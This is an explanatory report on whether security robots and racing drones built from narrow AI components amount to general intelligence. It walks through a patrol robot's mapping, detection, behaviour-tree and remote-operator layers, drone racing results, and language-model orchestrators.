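# Apparent general intelligence in drones and security robots built from narrow AI

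## Narrow, general and composite systems

An autonomous security robot is a ground robot or drone that patrols, watches or controls access with little moment-to-moment human direction. American shopping centres, airports, apartment complexes and police departments have tried them for about a decade. One robot, patrolling a car park at two in the morning, finds a man standing between two parked cars. It stops. A voice from its loudspeaker tells him that the car park is closed, and the robot sends his picture to a guard, who sets off on foot. Once the man has left, the robot finishes its round and returns to its dock to charge.

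Machines on the market have the equipment for all of this. *Security robot comes to downtown Hayward*, a City of Hayward notice about a pilot project in a Californian parking garage, describes the K5, a 398-pound wheeled robot with person detection, thermal detection, a two-way intercom, a broadcast speaker and automatic recharging. Its maker, Knightscope, says it patrols for an average of two and a half to three hours between charges and takes 20 to 30 minutes to recharge.

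A human guard who did these things in this order would understand the job, so an onlooker easily credits the robot with the same understanding. Yet each skill may come from a separate program built for one purpose. This raises the questions of whether parts that each do one thing can produce behaviour that looks general, what would make the whole machine actually general, and what the consequences of a wrong answer would be.

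### The terms

A *narrow component* is a program that does one kind of task and that people must rebuild or retrain before it can do another. The patrol robot's person detector, for example, marks human shapes in camera images. It does not read number plates, and it has no output for whether the man between the cars is holding a key or a crowbar. Researchers have long used "narrow AI" in this sense. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, included chess, medical diagnosis and car driving among their examples.

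A *composite system* is a machine whose behaviour comes from several components passing results to one another. In the car park, the detector's output might prompt separate programs to stop the wheels, start the warning and send the alert. A composite system can be narrow or general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access, and classes it as general-purpose.

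*General intelligence* is the ability to do well at many different tasks, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Wang and Goertzel likewise describe a capability that extends to "fundamentally new areas". Suppose the patrol robot finds a burst pipe and has no rule about pipes. A generally intelligent robot would work out that the cars on the lower level are at risk and that it should call the building's owner rather than the police. It would also keep drivers off the wet ramp.

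Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed precise definition, as Goertzel (2023) acknowledges in *Generative AI vs. AGI*. Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, does not see this as a serious problem, since biologists study viruses without a precise definition of life. Some researchers have proposed formal measures, but the plain definition is enough to begin with. Goertzel also points out that no real system, humans included, is general without limit. Generality comes in degrees, and a patrol robot could have a little of it while remaining far less general than a person.

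*Transfer* means using what was learned on one task to do another. A patrol robot would show transfer if it learned in a car park how people move when they are looking for their car, then used that knowledge to pick out lost visitors in a hospital corridor. Avoiding pillars in the hospital as it did in the car park is a much weaker case, because only the location has changed and the task is the same.

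A situation is *out of distribution* when it is unlike those a component was trained or designed for. Manufacturers sometimes specify the boundary. Knightscope, for example, specifies garage ramps with a slope of up to 20 per cent and outside temperatures from 0 to 115 degrees Fahrenheit, so a steeper ramp is known in advance to be out of distribution. Nobody can specify the boundary as precisely for a component that has learned from examples, and people tend to find it by accident or by deliberately trying to trip the component up.

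The best-known mischievous example comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. Hauptman (2023), in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, retold how a squad of US Marines tried to get past a human-detection system developed by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*, eight Marines took part and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres. Two more approached under a cardboard box, and WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) reports that they giggled audibly all the way. Another held branches and was disguised as a tree. The detector had learned to recognise people walking, so it missed Marines who moved through the traffic circle in other ways.

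This anecdote about a system under test has been retold several times and includes no error rate, but it shows how sharp the boundary of a narrow system's competence can be. A human sentry who had never seen a giggling box would still have gone over to look. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, says in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" outside their training data.

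### Who does the work when the task changes

According to Goertzel, a practical sign that a system is narrow is that people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure it after a small change in context or required behaviour before it performs as well as it did. Humans mostly adapt to such changes by themselves.

Suppose the manager of the car park decides that people waiting for the night bus may shelter by the entrance, but that security should challenge anyone who tries a door handle. A new guard needs one sentence of instruction. If a robot's warning depends on a person detector and a timetable, somebody has to collect footage of hands on door handles, train a component on it, and rewrite the rule that sets off the loudspeaker. A week later the guard and the robot may behave identically, and a visitor who sees only that behaviour cannot tell that the guard adapted to the instruction while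 other people had to adapt the robot.

The mark is rough because "a little" has no unit. The guard also needed instructions, so the contrast is between instructing a system and rebuilding it. That contrast is harder to draw when a robot accepts instructions in ordinary language.

Goertzel argued in 2023 that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, were narrow AI that often did not look narrow, because the range of tasks they had absorbed from the internet was wider than any one person's. He preferred to call them "closed-scope". Whether or not he was right about the models of that year, a wide scope makes a robot harder to test. A tester can change the task five times, stay within the scope each time, and conclude that the machine adapts to anything. If engineers have to rework the system after one small change, that is strong evidence that it is narrow. A run of successes is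 weaker evidence that it is general, because the tester may not yet have reached the edge of its scope.

### Autonomy, breadth and generality

Descriptions of security robots often conflate three properties: *autonomy* (acting without a person), *breadth* (having many skills) and *generality* (coping with new tasks). A robot can have some of these without the others.

A self-driving car has autonomy without the other two. Nobody steers it, and it may handle a very difficult task well, but it can only drive and could not, for example, guard a car park.

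A robot that went on trial on 19 June at a bus terminal in Kuala Lumpur is a good example of breadth. In The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL's bus terminal*, the company that manages security there says the robot recognises faces and detects unattended bags, smoking, blocked paths, overcrowding and people lying on the ground. It also carries a first aid kit and a defibrillator. But when it detects a breach, it alerts a controller, who assesses the scene, speaks to passengers through the robot's audio system and sends the nearest guard. Adding detectors can broaden the robot's abilities indefinitely without making it any better at handling a situation for which it has no detector. A smartphone separates breadth from autonomy more clearly than the robot, which does patrol. The phone recognises faces, gives directions and translates menus, mostly when somebody taps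 the screen.

A single robot can also do jobs from different trades. *Viabot's sweeping robot is also a surveillance platform* (Stan, 2026) describes a machine that sweeps outdoor property, swaps its own batteries and uses the same sensors to flag loitering to human staff. The combination of cleaning and security work is impressive, but it does not show that the robot could quickly take up another trade.

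Generality is the hardest property to find alone. The closest example is a chatbot with no tools attached, which can answer requests that nobody foresaw but waits for each one and cannot move physical objects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says general-purpose systems can converse fluently in many languages and solve well-posed mathematics problems at graduate level. It also reports that most experts thought these systems could not do useful work through robots, such as housework. A chatbot therefore separates generality from autonomy and bodily skill, but not from breadth, because its breadth in text is enormous. On Goertzel's view, it lacks true generality altogether. Generality without breadth would look more like a guard on his first night, who can do very little yet but can learn the rest. No product on sale is an obvious example.

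Robot dogs in Atlanta show why these distinctions matter. WSB-TV's *Robotic 'dog' patrols metro Atlanta, helping stop crime before it happens* (2026) describes a video much like the scene in the car park. Two suspected burglars are looking into cars at an apartment complex when a robot dog approaches, a voice orders them to get back, and they run. Bryan Dinner, who runs Undaunted, the company behind the dogs, told the station that there is a person "on the other side of every robot", speaking through it, though a viewer could think the dog had noticed the crime, judged it and dealt with it by itself. In WSB-TV's *Robot security helps catch break-in suspect at Atlanta apartments*, a report on an arrest in May, he said residents like the programme because humans control it and AI does not drive it.

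The dog in the video can cope with the unexpected, quite possibly better than any other machine mentioned so far, because it has a *remote operator*, a person at a distance who takes over or decides when the machine cannot. The general intelligence is real, but it belongs to the operator. FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool': Robotic dog chases intruder from Castleberry Hills apartments* calls the dogs autonomous, although it also explains that a human team checks the camera alerts and sends the dog out. That story counted 60 dogs. By late October 2026, there were 134 in apartment complexes across the metropolitan area, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026). Many tenants therefore live alongside a robot whose conversation comes from a person, and they may judge other robots by it.

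Many products fall between the Atlanta dogs and a fully self-directed machine. Equipment World's *DroneDog Security Robot Patrols Your Jobsites So You Don't Have To* describes a four-legged robot from Asylon that follows programmed patrol routes and retreats to a kennel-like case to recharge. Human analysts watch and can intervene. DroneDog patrols automatically, but people program its route, which matters by Goertzel's criterion.

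### "Robotic general intelligence"

Some people in the security trade expect much more than this. In August 2026 the Security Industry Association, a US trade body, carried a guest article, *RGI on the Path to AGI*, by Brian Karas, the founder of Pelican Zero and a member of the association's AI advisory board. Karas thinks AGI is still far away, chiefly because software lacks perception and touch, and proposes that "robotic general intelligence" will come first. His reasons are that physical work has clear criteria for success, a customer willing to pay, and a supply of data that grows as the robots work. He names security as one field where the change might become visible early.

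This is the opinion of one vendor's founder. The association prints a disclaimer beneath it, and Karas hedges it with "I think it might be" and "if my thesis is correct". His examples are a newer model of humanoid robot replacing an older one at a BMW factory in South Carolina, and an unnamed technology company's trial of several robot platforms at four facilities. They show that firms are buying and testing robots, but neither shows a robot managing a task that nobody prepared it for.

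The mechanism Karas describes has a similar gap. Robots refine a task and immediately share the refinement with every other robot doing the same task. A fleet of entirely narrow machines could do that, and would get very good at the one task. General intelligence would require transfer, meaning that the refinement also helps with a different task, and the article gives no example of this. The order of events so far also seems to count against his view, since the systems that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls general-purpose became capable in text while they still couldn't do housework. Karas could answer that a chatbot without a grasp of the physical world was never generally intelligent, in which case the disagreement is more about the definition than the forecast.

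Interest in the question extends beyond companies that sell robots. A paper from RAND, the US policy research institute, on the convergence of robotics with the most advanced AI treats the possible spread of robots embodying AGI as a national security risk. *Narrow and general intelligence* (Markose, Prescott and colleagues, 2026), published in a robotics journal, discusses the distinction across humans, AI and robots.

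### Two ways to be wrong

One possible error is to credit a composite with an understanding that neither its parts nor their combination has. In its mild form, this error costs money. The city of Dublin, Ohio, put a Knightscope robot in a parking garage in July 2025 and ended the programme in May 2026, at a net cost of $67,548. Vugrincic (2026) reports in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* that the robot identified no criminal incidents in nearly ten months and that the city found it "did not fully meet our operational needs". A Proof News investigation co-published with 404 Media found at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended.

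These figures may have other explanations. A robot may identify no crime in a garage because little crime happens there, and some programmes end for lack of funds, as the city of Salem, Oregon, said of its own. Cancelled contracts show that customers were disappointed, but perhaps only some of that disappointment came from mistaking a set of detectors for a guard. The mistake is serious when someone relies on the robot in an emergency that none of its components can handle.

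The opposite error is to overlook generality in a composite that has it. An inspector who tests the detector, the route planner and the speech program separately will correctly find that each is a specialist. But if the combination had begun to handle tasks that nobody prepared it for, these tests would miss it, and the owner would go on supervising the machine as a narrow system. Nothing reported about the machines in Dublin, Atlanta or Kuala Lumpur suggests that this has happened there. To find out, somebody would have to give the whole machine a new task without help from its engineers.

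## How narrow components make up a patrol robot or a drone

A conventional patrol robot runs a chain of programs. Some turn sensor measurements into a position, a list of objects and occasionally an alarm, and another picks the next action. The design is standard enough that a FindRoles advertisement for a senior robotics engineer lists most of it in a few lines, from mapping and object detection to behaviour trees for patrol and docking.

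One such design is public in unusual detail because students are building it. Five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University are working with Knightscope on software for the K7, a large outdoor robot that the company is still developing. *PatrolKnight* (Dong, Ko and colleagues, 2026) lists the components, their tests and the results. In April 2026 the prototype steered the K7 only in simulation, and it does not show exactly what software runs on robots already on patrol.

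### Where the robot is

A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever its beam hits, wheel sensors count turns, an inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, and a camera records a grid of brightness and colour. The grid does not mark where a man ends and the car behind him begins. Every later component works from these numbers, so the robot cannot use information its sensors don't capture, such as a smell of petrol.

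A robot can estimate its rough position by counting wheel turns, but wheels slip and the error grows with every metre. It therefore needs landmarks and a map that shows them. Simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM, produces the map and the position together. As the robot moves, the program lines up each new laser scan with the earlier ones, works out from the fit how far the robot has moved, and adds new walls and pillars to the map. When the robot returns to a place it has already scanned, the program can spread the accumulated error over the whole loop.

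People often map a robot's surroundings in advance. One hospital's security team spent about a day mapping two floors for its robots, according to Popular Science's *This egg-shaped security robot is now roaming hospitals*. The Carnegie Mellon students also clean their map by deleting moving objects and stray points. The finished map of a car park shows pillars and walls but no people, so it works for navigation but leaves out the activity a guard is there to watch.

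On patrol, the robot has to locate itself on the map. The student prototype does this with a particle filter, which makes many guesses about the robot's position and heading. The filter moves each guess as the wheels turn, scores it by how well the real scan matches what a robot at that spot would measure, and keeps the better guesses. In the students' tests on a small racing car, the software found the starting position in all 30 trials, in under half a second on average.

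A Kalman filter does a similar job with one best guess and a figure for its uncertainty. Suppose the wheel count puts the robot 10.0 metres along a row, with a typical error of 20 centimetres, and the laser puts it at 10.3 metres, with a typical error of 10. The filter computes:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the typical error squared) of the prediction and R is that of the measurement. Here P is 0.04 and R is 0.01, so K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 10.24 metres. The estimate has moved most of the way towards the laser's measurement because the laser is more precise, and the remaining error of about 9 centimetres is smaller than the error of either source alone. The filter repeats this calculation many times a second. A real robot estimates several quantities at once, so the variances become matrices, but the weighing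 works the same way.

All this work produces a pair of coordinates and a heading. At a given spot, they are the same at any time of day and equally accurate whether or not a burglary is happening nearby.

### What is around it

An object detector takes in a camera image and puts out boxes, each with a label and a score, such as "person, 0.91". A simple detector processes each image separately. A tracker links the results by predicting where each box should be next, matching the predictions with the new boxes, and giving each tracked object a number. The label "person" then becomes "person 17, in view for nine seconds". The number doesn't show who the person is, what he has done before or why he is there, and if he walks behind a van, he may be given a new number when he reappears. The students' tracker passed its test of following a person hidden for fewer than 50 frames, but the students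 still list it as inaccurate when one person passes behind another.

Alarm rules combine these outputs with facts that people have typed in. A simple rule might raise an alarm for any person inside a marked area after 23:00, regardless of why they are there. ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals, argues that machines can flag suspicious-looking behaviour but only humans can interpret the intent behind it. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but it is correct for a rule that uses only a place, a label and a time.

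Some earlier patrol robots had an even simpler trigger. *The Application of a Dendritic Cell Algorithm to a Robotic Classifier* (2010) describes an American military project in which the robot stood still while it looked for movement, because movement is harder to detect when the camera's own motion makes the whole scene appear to move. A robot that stops like this looks attentive to anyone watching. Once the robot had detected something moving, other sensors helped establish whether it was human.

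Engineers can also have the robot learn what is normal and flag departures from it. *The STRANDS Project* (2016) describes a robot called Bob that patrolled an office of the security company G4S in Tewkesbury, England. Bob built models of the rooms, the objects and how people moved through them, and raised alerts when something did not match them. It also checked for open fire exits. But unusual behaviour is not always suspicious. For example, a cleaner who changes shifts will seem unusual for a while.

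The Carnegie Mellon prototype uses three models to analyze posture. The first marks a person's joints, the second scores how abnormal their movement is, and the third, a text classifier, picks a label. The students wanted the component to flag throwing, jumping, pushing, cycling, fighting, chasing, loitering, hiding and ball games more than half the time. It missed that target, and they describe it as slow and inaccurate.

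False alarms are a general problem. *Collective Anomaly Perception During Multi-Robot Patrol* (2023) assumes that a detected anomaly is quite likely to be false, and proposes that several robots inspect it and pool their findings. This should remove random errors, but it would do much less about a blind spot that every robot in the fleet shares.

### Getting there and speaking

The route planner takes a map, the robot's position and a list of waypoints, and outputs a path. *Collective Anomaly Perception During Multi-Robot Patrol* explains that researchers commonly score patrol routes by "idleness", the time between visits to each point, and try to keep both the average and the worst case low. A robot on such a route visits a corner where nothing has ever happened as often as one with repeated break-ins, unless somebody gives the second corner more weight.

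The path must also be drivable. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Requirements* requires a path that stays at least five centimetres from obstacles and takes no more than five seconds to find. On the K7, a self-driving package called Autoware is meant to handle stopping for obstacles and steering round them. For this task, a person counts as an obstacle in the same way a shopping trolley does.

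A controller then turns the path into steering. The students use a method called pure pursuit, which picks a point a short way ahead on the path, steers along an arc to it, and then picks the next point. A lower-level motor controller compares the actual wheel speed with the commanded speed and adjusts the current. These steps are the same whether the robot is approaching an intruder or returning to charge, except for the list of points it follows.

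Speech can be the simplest component. The program receives a number and plays the recording with that number through the loudspeaker. With synthetic speech, it receives a sentence and computes the sound. Neither version takes in what people say, so a robot needs further components, or a person on the intercom, to answer them.

Even so, recorded sound can do a lot to make a robot seem intelligent. Insurance Journal's *Robot Adds to Security at Posh Houston Shopping Center* (2017) describes a Knightscope robot whose human boss kept stepping into its path. The robot turned slowly, scanning for a way past, played a deep voice saying "Excuse me", and rolled off whistling a tune. "It's pretty patient," said a manager at the firm that monitored the centre. An obstacle sensor, a planner that keeps searching for a route and two sound files would be enough to make it seem so.

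### Choosing the next action

A separate component, the *orchestrator*, decides what the robot should do next by choosing which other component acts and for what purpose. The *executor*, which here consists of the planner and the motor control, turns that decision into movement. Engineers conventionally use a state machine or a behaviour tree as the orchestrator, and they usually write it by hand. In some newer robots, the orchestrator is a language model.

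A finite state machine is a list of states with rules for moving between them. For example, the robot stays in "patrol" until the detector reports a person, then switches to "investigate". This is easy to follow while the list is short, but *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) points out that N modules can have N² transitions, so five states allow up to 25. Anyone who adds a sixth state for fires has to decide, for each of the other five, whether the robot may leave it for a fire and where it goes afterwards. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) compares these transitions to GOTO, an instruction that jumps to another place in the code and that modern languages have abandoned.

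Behaviour trees come from computer games. Walking and grasping are hard research problems in robotics but trivial for a character on a screen, so game programmers accumulated large sets of skills earlier and were the first to struggle with the many transitions between them. *Behavior Trees for Robust Task Level Control in Robotic Applications* (2023) explains that a signal called a tick starts at the tree's root at regular intervals and passes down through the branches. Each node that receives the tick does its work and returns Success, Failure or, if it needs more time, Running.

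*Behavior Trees in Action* (2020) distinguishes four basic types of control node, of which the car park needs two. A *sequence* runs its steps in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. A *selector* tries its branches in order and stops at the first one that does not fail. The leaves of the tree are conditions, which check something, and actions, which do something. A small tree for the robot in the car park could look like this:

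```
SELECTOR: on every tick, start at the top
|
|-- RECHARGE       battery below 20%?
|                  -> drive to dock -> charge until full
|
|-- CALL FOR HELP  person already warned and still here?
|                  -> send picture to guard -> wait until person is gone
|
|-- WARN           person within 6 metres?
|                  -> stop -> play "car park closed" -> wait 20 seconds
|
|-- INVESTIGATE    person in view?
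|                  -> drive to within 6 metres
|
|-- PATROL         drive to next waypoint
```

Each branch is a sequence, and in this version a sequence that is still running resumes at the step it had reached. A person counts as warned once the 20 seconds have passed. With nobody in view and a full battery, the first four conditions fail on every tick and the robot patrols. When a person appears, INVESTIGATE takes over from PATROL without anyone having written a transition between them. To make the robot respond to fires, an engineer adds one branch at the position that matches its priority.

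A behavior's height in the tree sets its priority. RECHARGE is at the top of this tree, so the robot deals with a low battery before an intruder. Whoever wrote the tree chose that order months earlier, and the robot does not weigh the two during its patrol.

State machines and behaviour trees differ more in how hard they are for engineers to work with than in what they can do. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) compares the two as controllers for a robot that moved about and handled objects. The choice did not affect how the robot behaved while solving the task, so an onlooker could not have told which one was in control. As the task grew more complex, however, the behaviour tree became easier to maintain than the state machine.

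### The car-park encounter, second by second

With this tree, the encounter from the beginning of the report runs as follows. The times and distances are invented, but each step uses only the components described above.

| Time | What an onlooker sees | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | The robot rolls along a row of cars. | PATROL supplies a waypoint; the planner and motor control do the driving. |
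| 02:00:04 | It turns towards a man between two cars. | The detector has boxed him in several images and the tracker has numbered him 17. INVESTIGATE sends the planner a point six metres from him. |
| 02:00:15 | It stops. | The distance to person 17 drops below six metres, so WARN takes over and sets the speed to zero. |
| 02:00:16 | A voice tells the man that the car park is closed. | The loudspeaker plays a recording. |
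| 02:00:20 | The robot stands and watches him. | A 20-second timer runs. The cameras record, as they have all night. |
| 02:00:40 | Nothing new. | Person 17 is still in view, so CALL FOR HELP sends his picture and position to the guard. |
| 02:00:55 | A guard sets off on foot. | The guard has looked at the picture and decided to go. |
| 02:01:30 | The man walks away, and the robot lingers. | The tracker has lost person 17 and allows five seconds for him to reappear. |
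| 02:01:35 | The robot drives on. | CALL FOR HELP has finished, so the next tick reaches PATROL. |
| 02:26:00 | It returns to its dock. | The battery is at 19 per cent, so RECHARGE takes over. |

The robot seems to notice the man, approach him, give him a fair chance to leave, lose patience and, when he has gone, decide that the matter is closed. Timers determine how long it gives him to leave and when it treats the matter as closed. If the man explains at 02:00:25 that he has dropped his keys, the timer keeps running because no component processes what he said.

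In the ten rows, only the guard makes a decision at the time. The other rows reflect a good deal of earlier judgment by people who are not there when the robot meets the man at two in the morning. Somebody decided that 20 seconds was reasonable, that six metres was close enough to be heard without being threatening, and that the robot should speak before it called anyone.

### The same man, injured

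Suppose the man is lying between the cars with a head injury. The map, position estimate, battery reading and timers stay the same. The person detector is the first component that could register a difference, but it can miss him if most of the people in its training images were standing or walking, much as DARPA's system missed the Marines who somersaulted. In that case, no branch above PATROL is triggered. At best, the laser detects him as an obstacle and the planner steers the robot around him at a safe distance.

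If the detector does find him, he becomes person 17 again and the sequence repeats. The robot stops six metres from an unconscious man, tells him the car park is closed and gives him 20 seconds to leave. When he doesn't leave, it sends his picture to the guard, who sees a man on the ground and calls an ambulance. The robot contributed to this good outcome, since without it the man might have lain there until morning. But its alert is identical to the one for a loiterer, and the guard is the first part of the system to register an injury.

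If the guard does not respond, the robot waits for person 17 to leave, which he cannot do. It stays beside him until the battery drops below 20 per cent. Then RECHARGE, at the top of the tree, takes over and the robot drives to its dock.

Engineers can add the missing component. The Carnegie Mellon prototype detects people lying on the ground by testing whether the box around a person is wider than it is high. The students found this simple rule quick and accurate, although the more elaborate analysis of movement had failed. However, the rule detects only posture. A casualty, a rough sleeper and a man looking under his car can all produce a wide box, and a casualty whose feet point at the camera may produce a narrow one.

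Under the students' plan in Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, the system flags somebody lying, loitering or trespassing, and the robot drives there. A security officer then watches the live video and either confirms the emergency or dismisses a false alarm, such as people playing frisbee. In April 2026, the robot's redirection and the verification screen were still on the to-do list.

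### Racing drones

A drone has many of the same parts as a patrol robot but must react far faster. The best-documented examples come from racing, where pilots steer small quadcopters through a course of gates, wearing goggles that show the drone's camera view. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, raced an autonomous drone called Swift against three human champions.

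Swift estimates its motion from camera images and an inertial unit, but this estimate drifts after a short time. To correct it, a neural network detects the corners of the gates in the camera images. Swift works out its position from these corners and a map of the course, and a Kalman filter combines that position with the running estimate. A second, small neural network converts the result into commands for thrust and rotation. Swift has no path planner, and it needs no behaviour tree because it has only one task.

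The second network learned to fly in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. It earned reward for moving towards the next gate and keeping it in view. A simulated drone flies more cleanly than a real one, so the researchers recorded real flights with an external motion-capture system, measured how they differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulation and trained the network further.

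The course had seven gates and a race lasted three laps. After the humans had practised for a week, Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. Of its ten defeats, four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with the opponent, about whom it has no information, and two from being slower. A human with a clear lead can ease off, but Swift always flies for the fastest expected time. Its makers think this makes it take too much risk when it is ahead and too little when it is behind.

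The comparison was slightly uneven, with advantages on both sides. Swift reacts in 40 milliseconds, against about 220 for an expert pilot, and uses inertial data that a pilot on the ground doesn't have. The humans had cameras with four times the refresh rate. They could also keep flying after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift was not trained to do. Swift's perception can also fail if the lighting changes the look of the course.

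Later racing drones do without some of the aids Swift relied on. *On Your Own* (2025) presents a drone that matches professional pilots without any motion-capture data for tuning. It has separate modules for vision, position estimation and control. In April 2025 a race in Abu Dhabi banned all external aids and allowed one camera per drone. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes one entry, also modular, that reached 43.2 km/h in the main time trial. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning drone, from Delft University of Technology, reached a top speed of about 100 km/h and beat three human world champions in a knockout.

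The Delft controller is a tiny neural network, with three layers of 64 neurons, that sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The system coped with faults that would have blinded a simpler one, and once completed the course with half its images corrupted. The knockout is weaker evidence than the headline suggests, because none of the three champions has a finishing time against the drone. The drone has no finishing time in the final either, although its makers count that race as a win. It was clearly fast, though, finishing its semi-final in 16.59 seconds. The faster of the two humans who lost in the semi-finals took 19.14 seconds when those two raced each other.

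The racing league A2RL (2026) reports that the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim beat an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in the best-of-nine final of its January 2026 championship, although the drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event. According to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, the score was four all before the last race, in which the drone hit a gate and could not recover. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told the newspaper that recovery was the difference between the two, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from another drone could also upset the machine. Kaufmann and colleagues listed largely the same weaknesses for Swift in 2023.

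Racing drones have become better at dealing with other drones in the air. In 2025 the Delft drone could not detect other drones, and in a four-drone race it flew into one it was about to lap. In 2026 the Delft team won the main multi-drone race. Such races remain hazardous, though. Khaleej Times describes one in which two of the four drones hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off and only one finished.

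These drones race at superhuman speed but are almost helpless outside a race. Swift would find no gates over a car park, so it would have nothing to correct its drift, and its control network was trained only with rewards tied to gates. The Delft drone would struggle even with gates of a different shape, because its vision relies on their being rectangular. Bahnam and colleagues observe that humans adapt to other shapes without any training. To turn either drone into a guard, engineers would have to give it a new detector, map and reward, then retrain it.

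### The remote operator as a component

The guard in the car park and the officer at the Carnegie Mellon screen should be counted as components too. They receive pictures and alerts, and they return a decision, a spoken sentence or a dispatch. A behaviour tree can represent the operator as a single leaf, "ask the operator", which returns Running while somebody looks at the screen and then Success or Failure. The rest of the tree works the same way whether a person or a program fills that leaf. In the students' planned system, the officer conveys their judgment of the scene to the robot only by pressing a button.

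As with the Atlanta robot dogs, the operator is the component that can handle situations nobody prepared for. The same person can tell a game of frisbee from a fight, recognise an injury and talk to a frightened driver.

In 2026 Knightscope reorganised its business around combining robots with people. In March it bought Event Risk, which supplies armed and unarmed guards (SecurityInfoWatch, *Knightscope Acquires Event Risk to Build Managed Security Services Platform*, 2026). Knightscope's founder and chief executive then described, in *Meet the Autonomous Security Force* (Li, 2026), seven levels through which an incident can rise. At the first three, robots and sensors detect activity, software sorts the alerts and closes the routine ones, and machines reposition themselves and issue automatic warnings. At the fourth, a human analyst verifies whatever is left and can speak to the person on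 the scene. At the fifth, a more senior analyst assesses the risk and makes the command decisions. Guards are the sixth level and the police the seventh.

So people do the work in the "autonomous" service from the fourth level up. Knightscope's *The Autonomous Security Force* concedes that a machine "cannot make the judgment call that matters", and its *Why Our Security Agents Are Owners* (2026) says, "The human IS the loop." In September Knightscope (2026) announced a brief on every human role in the service, from the first check of an alert to the last person on site. Knightscope has good reason to praise guards because it has just bought a guard firm, but it also sells robots and would gain from claiming more for them.

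The division of labour varies by site. Uncrewed Systems' *Knightscope K5 robot* explains that police customers can send the robot's video to their own dispatchers or officers, while Knightscope analysts watch round the clock for customers such as apartment complexes. Other staff monitor the health of the robots themselves. Knightscope says its monitoring service has also covered broadcast messages and the intercom. The same loudspeaker may therefore carry a recording or an analyst's live voice, and a passer-by can tell which only by asking it something.

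In such a service, people exercise nearly all of the judgment that a member of the public would notice. They hold the conversation, decide that somebody is in trouble and call the police. The software's decisions are harder to see. Li writes that roughly nine in ten alarms from older systems are false and that his software clears routine events before they reach a person. If it works as described, it makes most of the decisions, each time deciding that nobody needs to look. If it wrongly classes an injured man as routine, the analyst who would have recognised the injury never sees him. Li gives no figures for how often this happens or how often analysts overrule the software. Fewer people may also be watching each site. In October, Knightscope (2026) advertised that a single analyst could now see, patrol and protect an entire site.

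In drone racing, people exercise their judgment between flights. The Delft drone steers itself, but its team trained several controllers and chose which one to use. These ranged from a cautious one that completed 88.4 per cent of its 43 flights to faster ones that were more likely to crash. After a crash or a repair, the team flew a lap with one of the safer controllers and used the recording to recalibrate the camera. The drone's boldness in the final, which a spectator might have admired, was a choice its engineers had made beforehand.

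A remote pilot may take over a security drone in mid-flight, and racing results cannot show how much that pilot contributes. To measure this, an operator would have to publish how many incidents the drone met, how often a person intervened, and what the drone would have done if nobody had.

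## Robots directed by a language model

A remote operator can handle unexpected situations because a person can make sense of almost any instruction or picture. Since about 2022, engineers have been giving large language models a similar job. The model receives an instruction in ordinary words, often with camera images, and chooses what the robot does next, while other software controls the movement. The language model replaces the state machine or behaviour tree as the orchestrator.

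### From a sentence to a movement

Suppose the manager of the car park types, "See whether anything is blocking the fire door on level two, and tell me what it is." Nobody wrote a branch for this. A robot with a language model as its orchestrator could carry it out in five steps:

1. A program around the model, called the harness, sends it the instruction, a map and a list of tools, such as "navigate to a point", "take a photo" and "send a message".
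2. The model finds the fire door on the map and writes a line of text that calls the navigation tool with a pair of coordinates.
3. The harness passes the coordinates to the route planner. From here the robot works like a conventional one.
4. When the robot arrives, the model calls for a photo. It then calls the message tool with the text "A shopping trolley is blocking the door."
5. The model declares the task finished and the harness stops asking it for actions.

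The model produces only text throughout, and ordinary navigation software is the executor.

If the manager also wants the trolley moved, the robot needs an arm and a different executor, such as a *vision-language-action model*. This is a single neural network that takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually train it on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. The orchestrator might send it "pull the trolley away from the door", and the model would output a stream of joint angles and gripper positions for the motor controllers to follow. Drones have a further layer at the bottom, the flight controller, which is firmware that keeps the drone level without a pilot's input. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) compares it to the part of the brain that keeps a person breathing during sleep.

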